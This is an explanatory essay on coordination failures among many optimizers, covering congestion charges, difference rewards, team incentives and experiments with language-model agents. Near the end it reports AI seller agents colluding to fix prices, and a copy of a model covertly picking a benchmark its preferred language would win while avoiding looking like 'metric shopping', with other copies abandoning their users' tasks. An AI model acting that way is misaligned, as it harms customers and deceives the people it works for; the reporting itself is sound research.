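Adding agents shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but does not change ρσ², so the error cannot fall below ρσ². Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured a variance of 0.021 for one model and a ρσ² of 0.010. Averaging over any number of such models would therefore remove at most about half the variance.

More capable models had more similar remainders, and whether both models in a pair came from the same company made no clear difference. This evidence is limited because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. The remainder also includes reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions, so some of the similarity may reflect shared good judgement rather than shared mistakes.

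The researchers then mixed language models with traders that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the signal of that value was fair, prices followed the true value more closely as the share of model traders rose. This held for all three models they used.

In another version, the models read eight comments each round that all claimed the signal was 25–30% too high. Prices became less accurate as more model traders joined. When only models were trading, the error was five to seven times that in markets with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, less often than the other two. With mixed, neutral comments, all three always traded in the right direction.

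A single decision-maker who believed the same comments would also have got the price wrong, so the cause was bad information, not a failure to coordinate. But similarity removes a safeguard, because in a more varied market some traders might have ignored the comments and profited by correcting the price. The simulation can't show how much that would help, because all the model traders in each run were copies of one model.

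### One algorithm for many employers

Researchers call widespread reliance on the same algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that it can do harm even in ordinary conditions, not only when something unusual happens that the algorithm can't handle. In their model, two competing firms screen job applicants, and each can use either its own judgement or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Both may adopt the algorithm and leave society worse off than before it existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can slow traffic for everyone.

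In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, half of all applicants are highly productive, and each of two firms hires a quarter of the applicants. Each firm's AI agent can study either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If one agent studies CVs and the other studies letters, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both study the same documents. Studying different documents helps because one firm can hire a good applicant whom the other rejected for a poor CV, instead of both firms making the same mistake.

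A loss of four percentage points is modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much welfare a certain kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that several algorithms provide better information than one, as long as the one is no better than any of the several. A shared algorithm that is much more accurate than its rivals could therefore still be worth using.

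The harm also depends on what firms do with the algorithm's advice and how the market responds. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), results improve greatly when firms account for competition over the same applicants instead of just following the recommendations. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which AI agents make almost identical choices on the first day. Whether their choices stay that similar depends on the market's institutions, as prices, capacity and ratings react to those choices.

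### Newer models on shared work

Anthropic has seen copies of its Claude models make very similar choices. When 30 agents started work on a software project at the same moment, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents had to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar problems.

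Anthropic also gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. It measured how many proposed changes the agents merged into the main version and how much they worked on the same files.

- **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes. Groups of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and merged few of them.
- **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files.
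- **Sonnet 5**, the newest model in the test, was the only one that both shared files and merged most of its work.

The newer models interfered with each other less, and keeping to separate files may even be a sensible solution. But every group produced a bad game, even those that merged more changes.

Capability helped more clearly in a test where groups of four agents chose between two options and each agent knew only some of the facts. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, so to choose correctly they had to share the facts that each knew alone. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so having to pool information made even the best groups less accurate.

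In these tests, better models helped when agents could talk or see one another's work, and when there was a right answer or a finished product to aim for. The evidence that capability does harm comes mostly from games in which agents must differ without communicating. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about similarity, because it comes from small experiments with few models, and Mori and Johnson's result may have other causes. Chong and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with a group of mid-range agents in place of the Pro agents. If the mid-range agents also lost once there were six of them, the problem would be that they shared a model, not that the model was too good.

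Communication doesn't guarantee a solution either. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), 20 GPT-4o agents could talk to those nearby and move in and out of a simulated bar that became crowded once 12 were inside. The number inside tended to settle slightly above that limit. Agents inside could tell when the bar was crowded, and one repeatedly left to make room, but the researchers hadn't told any of them to keep the numbers down.

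Mori and Johnson's four agents could have avoided both overload and waste by forming two pairs and taking turns. Any of the larger models could probably have described this schedule. But the agents couldn't send messages or tell one another apart, so none could determine which pair it was in.

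## Can a better individual metric repair the failure?

In most of the failures so far, each optimizer's metric left out the harm its choices did to others. The most direct repair is to add that harm to the metric. Pigou proposed doing this for his two roads by taxing the crowded one, and in theory it works perfectly.

When a share x of the drivers use the narrow road, a trip on it takes x hours. One more driver delays each of the others there only slightly, but the delays add up to x hours, or half an hour when half the drivers use the road.

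Suppose every driver has to add this delay to their own travel time. The narrow road then counts as x + x = 2x hours. The wide road doesn't slow down with traffic, so it still counts as one hour. Drivers join the narrow road as long as 2x is less than 1, so they stop at x = ½. This split minimizes the average trip time, which falls from an hour to 0.75 hours.

On any other road, the charge is x · t′(x), where t(x) is the travel time and t′(x) is the rate at which it rises with traffic. On the road that took x¹⁰ hours, the travel time plus the charge is 11x¹⁰ hours. This total reaches one hour when 79% of the drivers take the road, the split that gives the shortest average trip.

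The same charge repairs Braess's network. Each of its two congestible roads takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it, and the charge adds another x/100, so drivers count 2x/100. They keep joining each road until this equals the 45 minutes that the alternative takes, which happens at 2,250 cars. This matches the dispatcher's plan without anyone directing the cars.

Whether drivers benefit depends on where the charge goes. If drivers pay it in real money, those on Pigou's narrow road save half an hour but pay what that time is worth, so they are no better off than in the jam. Drivers on the wide road are no better off either, and whoever collects the money gets the whole gain. If the collector divides it equally among all the drivers, each gets back 15 minutes' worth and everyone gains. A navigation app could instead count the charge when ranking routes, without billing anyone. Nobody would then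 pay for the time saved, but half the users would get a 60-minute route and the other half a 30-minute one.

### Rewarding the difference each agent makes

The idea also works beyond roads. Let G be the group outcome, aᵢ the action of agent i, and a₋ᵢ the actions of everyone else. Choose a default action dᵢ for the agent, such as staying at home. The agent's *difference reward* is

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(dᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

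which is the group outcome minus what it would have been if the agent had taken the default action and everyone else had done the same as before.

Now suppose the agent switches from aᵢ to another action bᵢ while the others stay put. The term G(dᵢ, a₋ᵢ) doesn't contain the agent's actual choice, so it doesn't change. The agent's reward therefore changes by

G(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

which is exactly the change in the group outcome. If a switch raises the agent's reward by 5, it also raises the group outcome by 5. This holds for any group outcome and any default action.

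Wolpert and Tumer give a version of this proof. They call the reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

Suppose the default for Bill and Rose is to keep their caps. By giving his cap away, Bill raises the total from 2 to 3 if Rose keeps hers, and from 3 to 4 if she gives hers away. His difference reward is therefore 1 for giving and 0 for keeping, whatever she does. The same is true for Rose, so both give their caps away.

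For a driver, the natural default is to stay at home, which would save the group the driver's own travel time plus the delay the driver causes everyone else. A driver who tries to raise the difference reward therefore behaves just like one who pays Pigou's charge.

Wolpert and Tumer point out that coordination can fail even when the individual metrics add up to the group outcome. The travel times of Pigou's drivers add up to the group's total, yet a driver can shorten their own trip while lengthening the total.

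### Why not reward everyone for the whole result?

A simpler metric, G itself, is also aligned with the group, because anything that raises an agent's reward raises the group outcome. But agents that learn by trial and error have trouble detecting their own effect on G, because everyone else's choices affect it too.

Suppose each of 101 agents has two possible actions, one that adds 1 to the group's total and one that subtracts 1. If the other 100 agents choose at random, their combined contribution typically varies by about 10 either way. An agent judging its actions by the group's total is looking for a difference of 2 within that noise, so it has to try each action about 200 times to be reasonably sure which is better. With 10,001 agents, it needs about 20,000 tries of each. With the difference reward, everyone else's contribution appears in both terms and cancels out, so one try of each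 is enough.

In most real problems, contributions don't simply add up, so only part of the noise cancels, and how much depends on what the designer subtracts. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, show that subtracting any quantity that the agent's own action doesn't affect keeps the reward aligned. They compared a fixed default with an average over the actions the agent might have taken. Each agent decided whether to include its one faulty measuring device, and the group tried to make the included devices' errors cancel out.

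In groups of 100, agents that learned from the whole-group reward did worse than a simple search that tried new combinations and kept any improvement. Agents that subtracted the average beat the search, by a factor of up to twenty with 1,000 devices. With a fixed default, however, adding devices improved results no faster than it did under random choice.

### The bar problem with 168 agents

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested these ideas on a version of Arthur's bar problem. Every week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights. A night with x people is worth x · e^(−x/6) to the group, which peaks at six people and falls towards zero as the bar fills up. The agents learn which night to pick from a weekly reward, and the researchers compared three:

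- an equal share of the value of the agent's own night
- the total value of all seven nights
- the difference reward, which is the value of the agent's night minus what it would have been without the agent.

Agents that received equal shares did badly, and their results got worse as they learned. An equal share is e^(−x/6), so an agent always gets more on a less crowded night, and the agents have reason to spread out evenly. With 24 people on every night, the formula gives a total of only about 3.1 for the week.

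Agents with the difference reward reached the best possible result, which works out at about 13.2. Because every agent has to pick a night, reaching it requires six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Adding an agent to a night that has six lowers that night's value, but adding one to a night that is already badly overcrowded does almost no harm, so the difference reward steers the surplus agents there.

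The whole-group reward led to the same result, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In another version, where only one night had any value, it took 1,250 weeks, more than four times as long.

The 132 people on the crowded night might not consider this a success. A difference reward encourages agents to improve whatever group outcome the designer chose, which here is a sum that doesn't account for who enjoys themselves.

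The proof also assumes that other agents don't react, and Wolpert and colleagues tested what happens when some agents copy others. They gave each "leader" two followers that always copied its choice of night. The leader's difference reward treated the followers' choices as fixed, and the researchers chose payoffs that made this as misleading as possible. The group's results started poor and got worse. After 500 weeks, a program looked for agents whose choices had moved together and gave each group of three a shared difference reward. Results quickly rose to the best possible level. Difference rewards can therefore work even when choices are correlated, provided that someone identifies which agents choose alike.

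### Routers that avoid Braess's paradox

Wolpert and Tumer also tested difference rewards on computer networks with 5 to 18 routers. Some routers always chose the lowest-cost path for their own packets, while others learned from an approximate difference reward. The table shows the average cost per packet in some cases where adding links made the first kind of router worse off.

| Network and load | Cheapest path, before | Cheapest path, after | Difference reward, before | Difference reward, after |
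|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 4 packets | 72.0 | 87.4 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| Butterfly, 2 per source | 123.3 | 133.3 | 124.0 | 122.5 |
| Ray, 4 per source | 165.4 | 197.7 | 166.0 | 165.6 |
| Ray, 6 per source | 186.7 | 205.1 | 187.4 | 191.6 |

The routers with the difference reward mostly avoided the paradox, although costs on the Ray network still rose slightly under the heaviest load. But an aligned metric helps little if an agent can't learn how to raise it, and these routers' learning method was very crude. Wolpert and Tumer therefore had a second program, which knew the load on every router, make about half the decisions. Without this help, the learning routers did about as well as the cheapest-path routers on the Hex network and worse on the Ray network.

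### When selfish adjustment settles down

Even if each agent's switch helps the group, it isn't obvious that the agents will ever stop switching. The economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that they do in *congestion games*, a large class of games in which players choose among resources such as roads, and the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it. His proof uses a number that falls whenever a player makes a switch that lowers their own cost. This number is the sum, over all roads, of the cost each user would face on arrival if the users of that road arrived one at a time.

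Suppose four drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow one that takes 15 minutes times the number of cars on it. With three cars on the narrow road and one on the wide road, Rosenthal's sum is (15 + 30 + 45) + 60 = 150.

| Cars on the narrow road | Rosenthal's sum | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 240 |
| 1 | 195 | 195 |
| 2 | 165 | 180 |
| 3 | 150 | 195 |
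| 4 | 150 | 240 |

When a driver switches roads, the sum loses its last entry for the old road, which equals the driver's old cost, and gains an entry for the new road, which equals the driver's new cost. The sum therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's own cost. A switch that lowers the driver's cost also lowers the sum, which can't keep falling forever because there are only finitely many ways to arrange the cars. Drivers who make such switches one at a time must eventually reach a Nash equilibrium. Games with a number like this are called *potential games*.

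This doesn't guarantee that the drivers settle on a good outcome. In the table, Rosenthal's sum is lowest with three or four cars on the narrow road, while total travel time is lowest with two. Pigou's charge removes the mismatch by making drivers count the delay they cause as well as their own travel time. Successive drivers on the narrow road then count 15, 45, 75 and 105 minutes, and Rosenthal's sum equals total travel time in every row. Difference rewards remove the mismatch in any game, because every switch that raises an agent's reward also improves the group outcome.

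Agents can still get stuck. Two hunters who both hunt hares get 6 between them. If one switches to the stag, the total falls to 3, so neither can raise their difference reward by switching alone, although hunting the stag together would bring in 8. Rosenthal's argument also requires players to move one at a time, so drivers who all react to the same traffic report at once can keep overshooting.

### Automated cars that count the delay they cause

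Recent simulations have tested a similar repair on automated cars that learn their routes by trial and error. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) starts with 22 simulated human drivers who choose between two routes, then replaces ten of them with automated cars. The shorter route was best both for each car and for the group, so even selfish cars had an incentive to take it.

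The selfish cars still failed to settle on it. Across three learning methods, they averaged 62 to 66 seconds per trip, and the human drivers averaged 64 to 70. When the cars' rewards also included the delay they caused, the cars averaged 58 to 59 seconds and the humans 51 to 52. The researchers limited how much the delay to any one driver could count, so this wasn't strictly a difference reward. There was no bad incentive to correct, so the added term helped by making the right choice easier to learn.

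The same paper tested ten automated cars among 111 travellers on a real street map, where selfish choices don't lead to the best outcome. Total travel time fell by 5 seconds out of more than seven and a half hours, which is well within the noise.

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test, which simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt, Germany, and 523 in Provins, France. The automated cars learned for 10,000 simulated days. To measure the delay a car caused, the researchers simulated the day again without it. They multiplied that delay by a weight and added it to the car's own travel time. The table shows how travel times in Ingolstadt changed when 40% of the vehicles became automated.

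| Weight on others' delay | Human drivers | Automated cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 1.7% slower | 3.7% faster | 0.5% faster |
| 0.1 | 1.1% slower | 3.8% faster | 0.9% faster |
| 0.2 | about 1.0% slower | about 2.5% faster | about 0.4% faster |

With a weight of 0.1, human drivers lost less time and the automated cars did no worse. The improvement for all vehicles together is no larger than the spread between the three repetitions, although the paper reports the same pattern in every repetition and in both cities.

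A weight of 1 would make this exactly a difference reward, so the proof suggests it should be best for total travel time. But in Ingolstadt, total travel time was slightly worse at a weight of 0.2 than with selfish cars, and in Provins it was also worse at a weight of 1. Noise is a plausible explanation, because removing one car from a detailed traffic simulation slightly changes the timing of many others, and the sum of those changes may vary a lot from day to day. A larger weight would then make the reward harder to learn from. If this is right, the best weight should move closer to 1 as learning methods improve.

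A small weight can also have a disproportionately large effect. If Pigou's drivers counted only a tenth of the delay they cause others, 91% of them would take the narrow road and the average trip would last 55 minutes. That is a third of the saving they would get by counting all of the delay. This doesn't hold on every network. The 2025 paper by Psarou and colleagues cites research in which tolls that were too low worked about as badly as no tolls.

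### How much do players have to share?

Players can also gain a stake in one another's success by agreeing to share what they earn. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calculates the least they must share for cooperation to become each player's best choice, whatever the others do.

Suppose Bill and Rose each keep a share s of what they get and hand the rest to the other. If Bill keeps his cap, he gains 1 and retains s of it, but Rose loses 2, of which he would have received 2(1 − s). Giving is therefore better for him when 2(1 − s) is greater than s, so s must be below two-thirds. For example, if each hands over 40% and Rose gives her cap, Bill gets 2 by giving his and 1.8 by keeping it. If she keeps hers, he gets 1.2 by giving and 1 by keeping. Both therefore give their caps out of self-interest, without anyone collecting a tax, and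 the payments they owe each other cancel out.

People have to share more of their earnings when each person's effects are spread over a large group. Suppose each of n people can give up 1 to provide benefits worth 2, divided equally among all the others. Under the paper's formula, each person must then keep less than 2/(n + 1) of their earnings, which is 18% in a group of ten and 2% in a group of 100. If people instead stand in a ring and each gift benefits only one neighbour, each person only has to share with the neighbour whose gift benefits them. They can then keep almost two-thirds of their earnings, however large the ring is.

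*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the same limit for learning agents in simulated worlds too complex for a formula. In one, agents pick apples from patches that regrow more slowly as the apples run out and stop regrowing once bare. Groups of two to four learned to leave enough apples for regrowth, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare.

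The researchers then had seven agents share more and more of their rewards. When each agent kept 33%, the group collected an average of 295 apples, and when each kept 29%, it collected 540. In another world, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, the limit on what each agent could keep was between 25% and 29%. One agent there became a full-time cleaner and relied on its share of the other agents' apples.

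In further training runs in both worlds, agents did best when they shared just enough, and slightly worse when they divided everything equally. This fits the earlier finding that whole-group rewards are hard to learn from. But sharing didn't solve every problem, since even the cooperative group of seven collected fewer apples than a single agent did alone.

Sharing didn't help in a third environment, where agents could eat mushrooms that rewarded only themselves or mushrooms that rewarded everyone. Eating a mushroom made more of its kind grow, so even a selfish agent did better in the long run by eating the ones that rewarded everyone. Agents discovered this only when the researchers first trained them in small groups. Their apparent selfishness was a mistake that a new metric couldn't correct.

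### Who works out the effect on others?

To set a difference reward or a charge, someone has to work out how each agent's choice affects the others. This was easy in the bar problem, because each agent needed to know only the attendance on its own night. Wolpert and Tumer's routers could each calculate part of this effect and pass it through the network, much as routers already share information about paths.

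It was much harder for the automated cars, because Ingolstadt had about 414 of them and simulating every training day again without each one took 4.14 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues reduced the total to about 2.5 million by running these simulations only for the 40% of automated cars whose choices had the largest effects. This kept 68% of the benefit to human drivers.

The effect on others also has to be part of every agent's metric, or the agents that count it may do worse than those that don't. When only the most influential 10% of the automated cars counted the delay they caused, their trips became 0.2% slower than before automation, while the selfish cars' trips became 4.2% faster. Some of this gap may come from which cars the researchers selected. But when they selected 10% at random, those cars' trips became 3.5% faster, still less than the selfish cars' 3.8%, so an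 owner who could choose would probably prefer a selfish car.

Reward sharing has a similar problem. It requires a binding agreement, and Willis and colleagues note that in some games a player who expects the others to cooperate anyway has no reason to sign one. A company that builds all the agents in a system can give them the new metric itself. But if drivers in a city use apps from competing companies, someone has to get every company to count the delays its users cause for everyone else.

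## Where do better individual metrics stop working?

Even if every navigation app counted the delays its users cause, drivers could still end up with a poor result. An optimizer whose metric includes its effects on others still may not know what the others are about to do.

In the stag hunt, a hunter who counts only their own payoff should hunt the stag only if they are more than 75% sure the other hunter will too. Suppose both hunters instead count the group's total, which is 8 if both hunt the stag, 6 if both hunt hares and 3 if they split up. If p is the chance that the other hunts the stag, hunting the stag brings an expected total of 3 + 5p and hunting hares brings 6 − 3p, so the stag is the better choice when p is above 37.5%. The new metric halves the confidence the hunters need, but two hunters who have only ever seen each other hunt hares will keep doing so.

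Attitudes to risk can also decide which outcome a group settles on. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves this for two models of learning in large populations. In both, agents settle on the safer outcome if they are risk-averse enough and on the better one if they are risk-seeking enough. A designer could therefore help by making agents more willing to take risks, though this would do harm where the danger is real.

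### Copies of the same model

Identical agents might avoid this problem, since each can predict the others by examining its own reasoning. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in one-round games without communication. Each model played against copies of itself and was told so. The scoring scale runs from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst Nash equilibrium in which all the copies use the same strategy.

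The two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat that equilibrium in nearly every kind of two-player game. The other 11, all small models with at most 14 billion parameters, did best when both copies had to choose the same thing. When the copies had to choose differently, several scored below −0.5. For the two vans, a score of −0.5 would mean colliding three times out of four, compared with half the time if they tossed coins.

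GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when its copies had to make different choices, so better models may be able to avoid the problem, though it's unclear how. Two copies that reason identically from identical information can't reliably choose differently, so something must have distinguished them. The copies may have used their positions in the game. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but they ran them as Player 1 and Player 2 and showed them the payoffs.

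*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from a game where two players want to attend the same event, but one prefers opera and the other football. In 11 of 12 pairings, the models settled mostly or entirely on opera, which the player in the first seat preferred, whichever model sat there. Opera was also the first option on the list, so the result could be due to either the seat or the list order, both arbitrary features of the setup that neither player's metric includes.

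The small models had more trouble in larger groups. In two-team games with four to six agents in total, eight of the 11 scored below zero on coordination even with only two options. With three options, the two best models also fell below zero. Sinishaw and colleagues left the frontier models out of these games because of cost, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

Similarity between optimizers can help when selfish metrics are the problem. In the cap game, suppose Bill believes that with probability b Rose will do whatever he does, and that otherwise she will keep her cap. Giving is then worth 2b to him and keeping is worth 1, so he should give if b is above one half. This reasoning is controversial because it treats Bill's choice as evidence of what someone like him will do, even though his choice doesn't cause Rose's.

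Some language models do reason this way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-round prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player. Without that information, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six of the nine cooperated every time when the stated similarity was 100%, and their cooperation rose mostly at scores of 60–80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a similarity of 80%, but never at 100%.

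Cooperation became much harder with more than two players. Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so agents might cooperate with partners that aren't similar to them. Similarity also cannot solve the vans' problem. If two exact copies each choose the north bay with probability p, they take different bays with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, the same as if each tossed a coin.

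### Shared goals and wasted money

Manheim's variant in which agents share one goal but still overspend is a harder case for better metrics, because the agents' goals already match.

Suppose two agents each have 10 units of money and bid for a resource of 20 units, which they receive in proportion to their bids. Each then produces the square root of the product of its share of the resource and its remaining money. Both want to maximize total production. If they bid the same token amount, each gets 10 units of the resource, keeps almost 10 units of money and produces about 10, for a total of about 20. Neither has a reason to bid more, and if both bid 5, either could raise the total by bidding less.

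The overspending returns if each agent assumes that the other will contribute nothing to the goal. Each then tries to maximize its own production, and at the Nash equilibrium both bid a third of their money. They still get 10 units of the resource each, but produce only 8.2 each, for a total of 16.3. As the number of agents grows, each agent's bid approaches half of its money.

Manheim does assume this kind of ignorance. His agents act "without any explicit coordination or a priori knowledge about the other agents", and neither side anticipates the clash. In the example, the waste would end if each agent received a believable message that the other wants the same thing and is just as good at producing it. A message might not stop scientists from competing for grants if each sincerely believes their own project would do the most good. They share a goal and use the right metric, but they disagree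 about the facts.

### When only some drivers change their metric

Suppose only half the drivers on Pigou's two roads count the delay they cause. The other half take the narrow road as long as it is faster than the wide one, so it carries half the traffic and takes 30 minutes. Drivers who count delay add the 30 minutes they would cause others to their own 30-minute trip, and the total of 60 is no better than the wide road. They therefore take the wide road and spend an hour on it.

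The table shows the result, in minutes, for other shares of adopters, meaning drivers who count the delay.

| Share who adopt | Adopters' average trip | Other drivers' trip | Average for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 54.6 |
| 25% | 60 | 45 | 48.8 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 75% | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| 100% | 45 | – | 45 |

Until half the drivers have adopted the new metric, the adopters gain nothing and the others get all the benefit. The adopters are no worse off than in the original jam, so generous people might well start. But as more drivers adopt the metric, an adopter would save more time by switching back, from about 6 minutes when 10% have adopted to about 30 minutes when half have.

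A principal that serves many drivers has more reason to act. Suppose one app serves half the drivers and wants only its own users to have short trips on average. It does best by sending half of them down each road. The narrow road then takes 45 minutes, and the app's users average 52.5, which is better than in the jam. But drivers who don't use the app all take 45 minutes, and the app's customers may notice.

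If users copy whatever seems to work best, competition can spread the metric that gives less weight to others. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a game in which a group must reach a target for total contributions or risk a shared loss. Within any one group, a player who contributes less ends up with more than the others. When the study selected models by their payoffs in a population of one group, the model that contributed least came to dominate. With a 90% risk of loss for missing the target, groups then reached it in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the study picked models at random.

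In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection favoured a different model at moderate and high risk, and that model achieved the best possible group outcome when it played copies of itself. This is probably because agents in these larger populations also competed with members of other groups, some of which had missed the target. The result didn't hold when selection was weak or when the study removed one of the candidate models, so it doesn't show that selection generally favours cooperation in large populations.

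### Dividing what a team produces

A team may see only its total output, not each member's contribution. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that such a team cannot get everyone to work at the best level just by dividing that output among its members.

Suppose four partners produce output equal to their total effort, and a partner who exerts effort e bears a cost of e²/2. Extra effort adds 1 to output per unit and has a marginal cost of e, so each partner should work until e = 1. Output is then 4 and the total cost of effort is 4 × ½ = 2, which leaves a surplus of 2.

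If they divide the output equally, however, each receives only a quarter of what their extra effort produces. A partner who maximizes e/4 − e²/2 chooses e = 0.25. Total output is then 1, the total cost of effort is 4 × 0.03125 = 0.125, and the surplus is 0.875. Each partner's best choice would still be 0.25 if the others worked harder.

No formula for dividing the output solves the problem. Suppose all four partners work at 1 and one of them eases off to 0.9. Output falls from 4 to 3.9, and that partner saves 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095 in effort. Deterring this requires cutting that partner's pay by at least 0.095 when output is 3.9. But nobody can tell from the output who eased off, so all four must take the same cut, and their combined pay must fall by at least 0.38. If they always divide exactly what they produced, it falls by only 0.1.

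An outside party changes this because the partners no longer have to divide everything they produce among themselves. They could agree that each gets 1 if output reaches 4, and that the outsider takes everything if it doesn't. If three partners work at 1, the fourth does too, because easing off would save them at most 0.5 and lose them their payment of 1.

This agreement has its own weaknesses. If output is 3.9, the outsider gets all of it and so could profit by bribing one partner to slack. And if nobody else works, a partner has no reason to start, because reaching the target alone would take an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to earn 1.

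Holmström's limit applies when people have to divide what they produce among themselves. A company that trains four programs to work together can give each one a score equal to the whole output, because the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Each program then does best by working at 1, although whole-group rewards are hard to learn from.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests AI agents on a two-player version of the problem. An agent can answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or it can look up a hidden danger in the other agent's task for a fee and post a warning. Each agent earns 0.15 for completing its own task safely, and the two share a bonus of 1 if both do.

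If its partner is helping, an agent gains by looking up the danger only if its share of the bonus exceeds 0.35 plus the fee. Both shares can't exceed one half, so once the fee is above 0.15, no division of the bonus gives both agents a reason to help. Yet with equal shares, each agent would do better if both helped than if neither did, as long as the fee was below 0.30. At a fee of 0.10, still with equal shares, it is stable for both agents to help or for neither to, and an agent gains by helping only if it is more than 90% sure its partner will help.

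To isolate the effect of the incentive, Malenfant used scripted partners and varied the share and the fee. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just too small to make helping worthwhile, and always helped when it was just large enough. Nemotron-3 Ultra was almost as exact. But Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of all decisions where helping left it worse off, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9%. Both Claude models could calculate the payoffs correctly. Their written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized protecting the other agent.

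So an agent may do better for the group than you would expect from the metric in its instructions. But Fable 5 was much less helpful when two copies played the whole game. At a fee of 0.15, it looked up the danger in only 5.6% of episodes, and the team never succeeded at any fee.

### What the designer doesn't know

Pigou's charge leads to the best split when there are many drivers who are each a tiny part of the traffic, but it can keep a few large users in a bad one. Suppose two vans each have their own road, which takes 10 minutes with one van on it and 20 with two. Each van can also reach the other's road by a 19-minute detour. After some roadworks, the vans are still using each other's roads, so each trip takes 19 + 10 = 29 minutes.

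If one van went back to its own road, it would share that road with the other van and take 20 minutes. A selfish driver would do this, and the second van would then move to its own empty road, so each trip would take 10 minutes. But a considerate driver adds the 10-minute delay to the other van and gets 30 minutes, which is worse than the current 29. Both considerate drivers therefore stay where they are, and their trips total 58 minutes instead of 20.

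In 2021, Dario Paccagnan and co-authors calculated the worst case for a limited number of users when travel times rise linearly with traffic. With selfish users, total travel time in a Nash equilibrium can be up to 2.5 times the lowest possible. Charging each user for the full delay they cause raises that limit to 3, while the best charges based only on each road's traffic lower it to about 2.01. These limits are for the worst possible network, and most networks would do much better. A designer who also knew where each van was going could fix this example by sending each down its own road.

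Often only the users have the information, and they may have a reason to misstate it. Suppose two van drivers want the same loading bay, and waiting would cost the first £10 and the second £7. A program gives the bay to whichever driver reports the larger cost, which minimizes the total cost if both are honest. But the second driver can win by reporting £11, and the first can then report £12, and so on until the reports no longer show whose cost is larger.

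One way to stop this is to charge the winner the cost the other van reported. To win, the second van would have to pay £10 to avoid a loss of £7, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The payment is Pigou's charge in another form, because it equals the harm the winner does to the loser. It has to go to someone outside, as in Holmström's team, because a loser who received it could gain by reporting a higher cost. Manheim notes that agents can exploit coordination mechanisms too, although careful design can sometimes prevent this.

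### Who chooses the group outcome?

Better coordination can harm people whose interests the group's goal leaves out. Anthropic had three to eight AI agents compete to sell the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. This was very successful coordination as measured by the sellers' total profit, so a difference reward based on that total would encourage price fixing. A difference reward that also counted the customers' interests would not.

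Agents can also try to influence the choice of metric. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, but told each to use a different programming language. In several runs, copies of Claude Mythos 5 agreed to let a performance test decide which language to use. The copy that wanted Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but Rust would probably win, and reminded itself not to "be seen as metric shopping". The losing copies accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had given them.

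### Critch and Christiano on aligned AI systems

AI safety researchers call a system *aligned* if it does what its principal wants. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch argues that aligning each system may not prevent a collective disaster.

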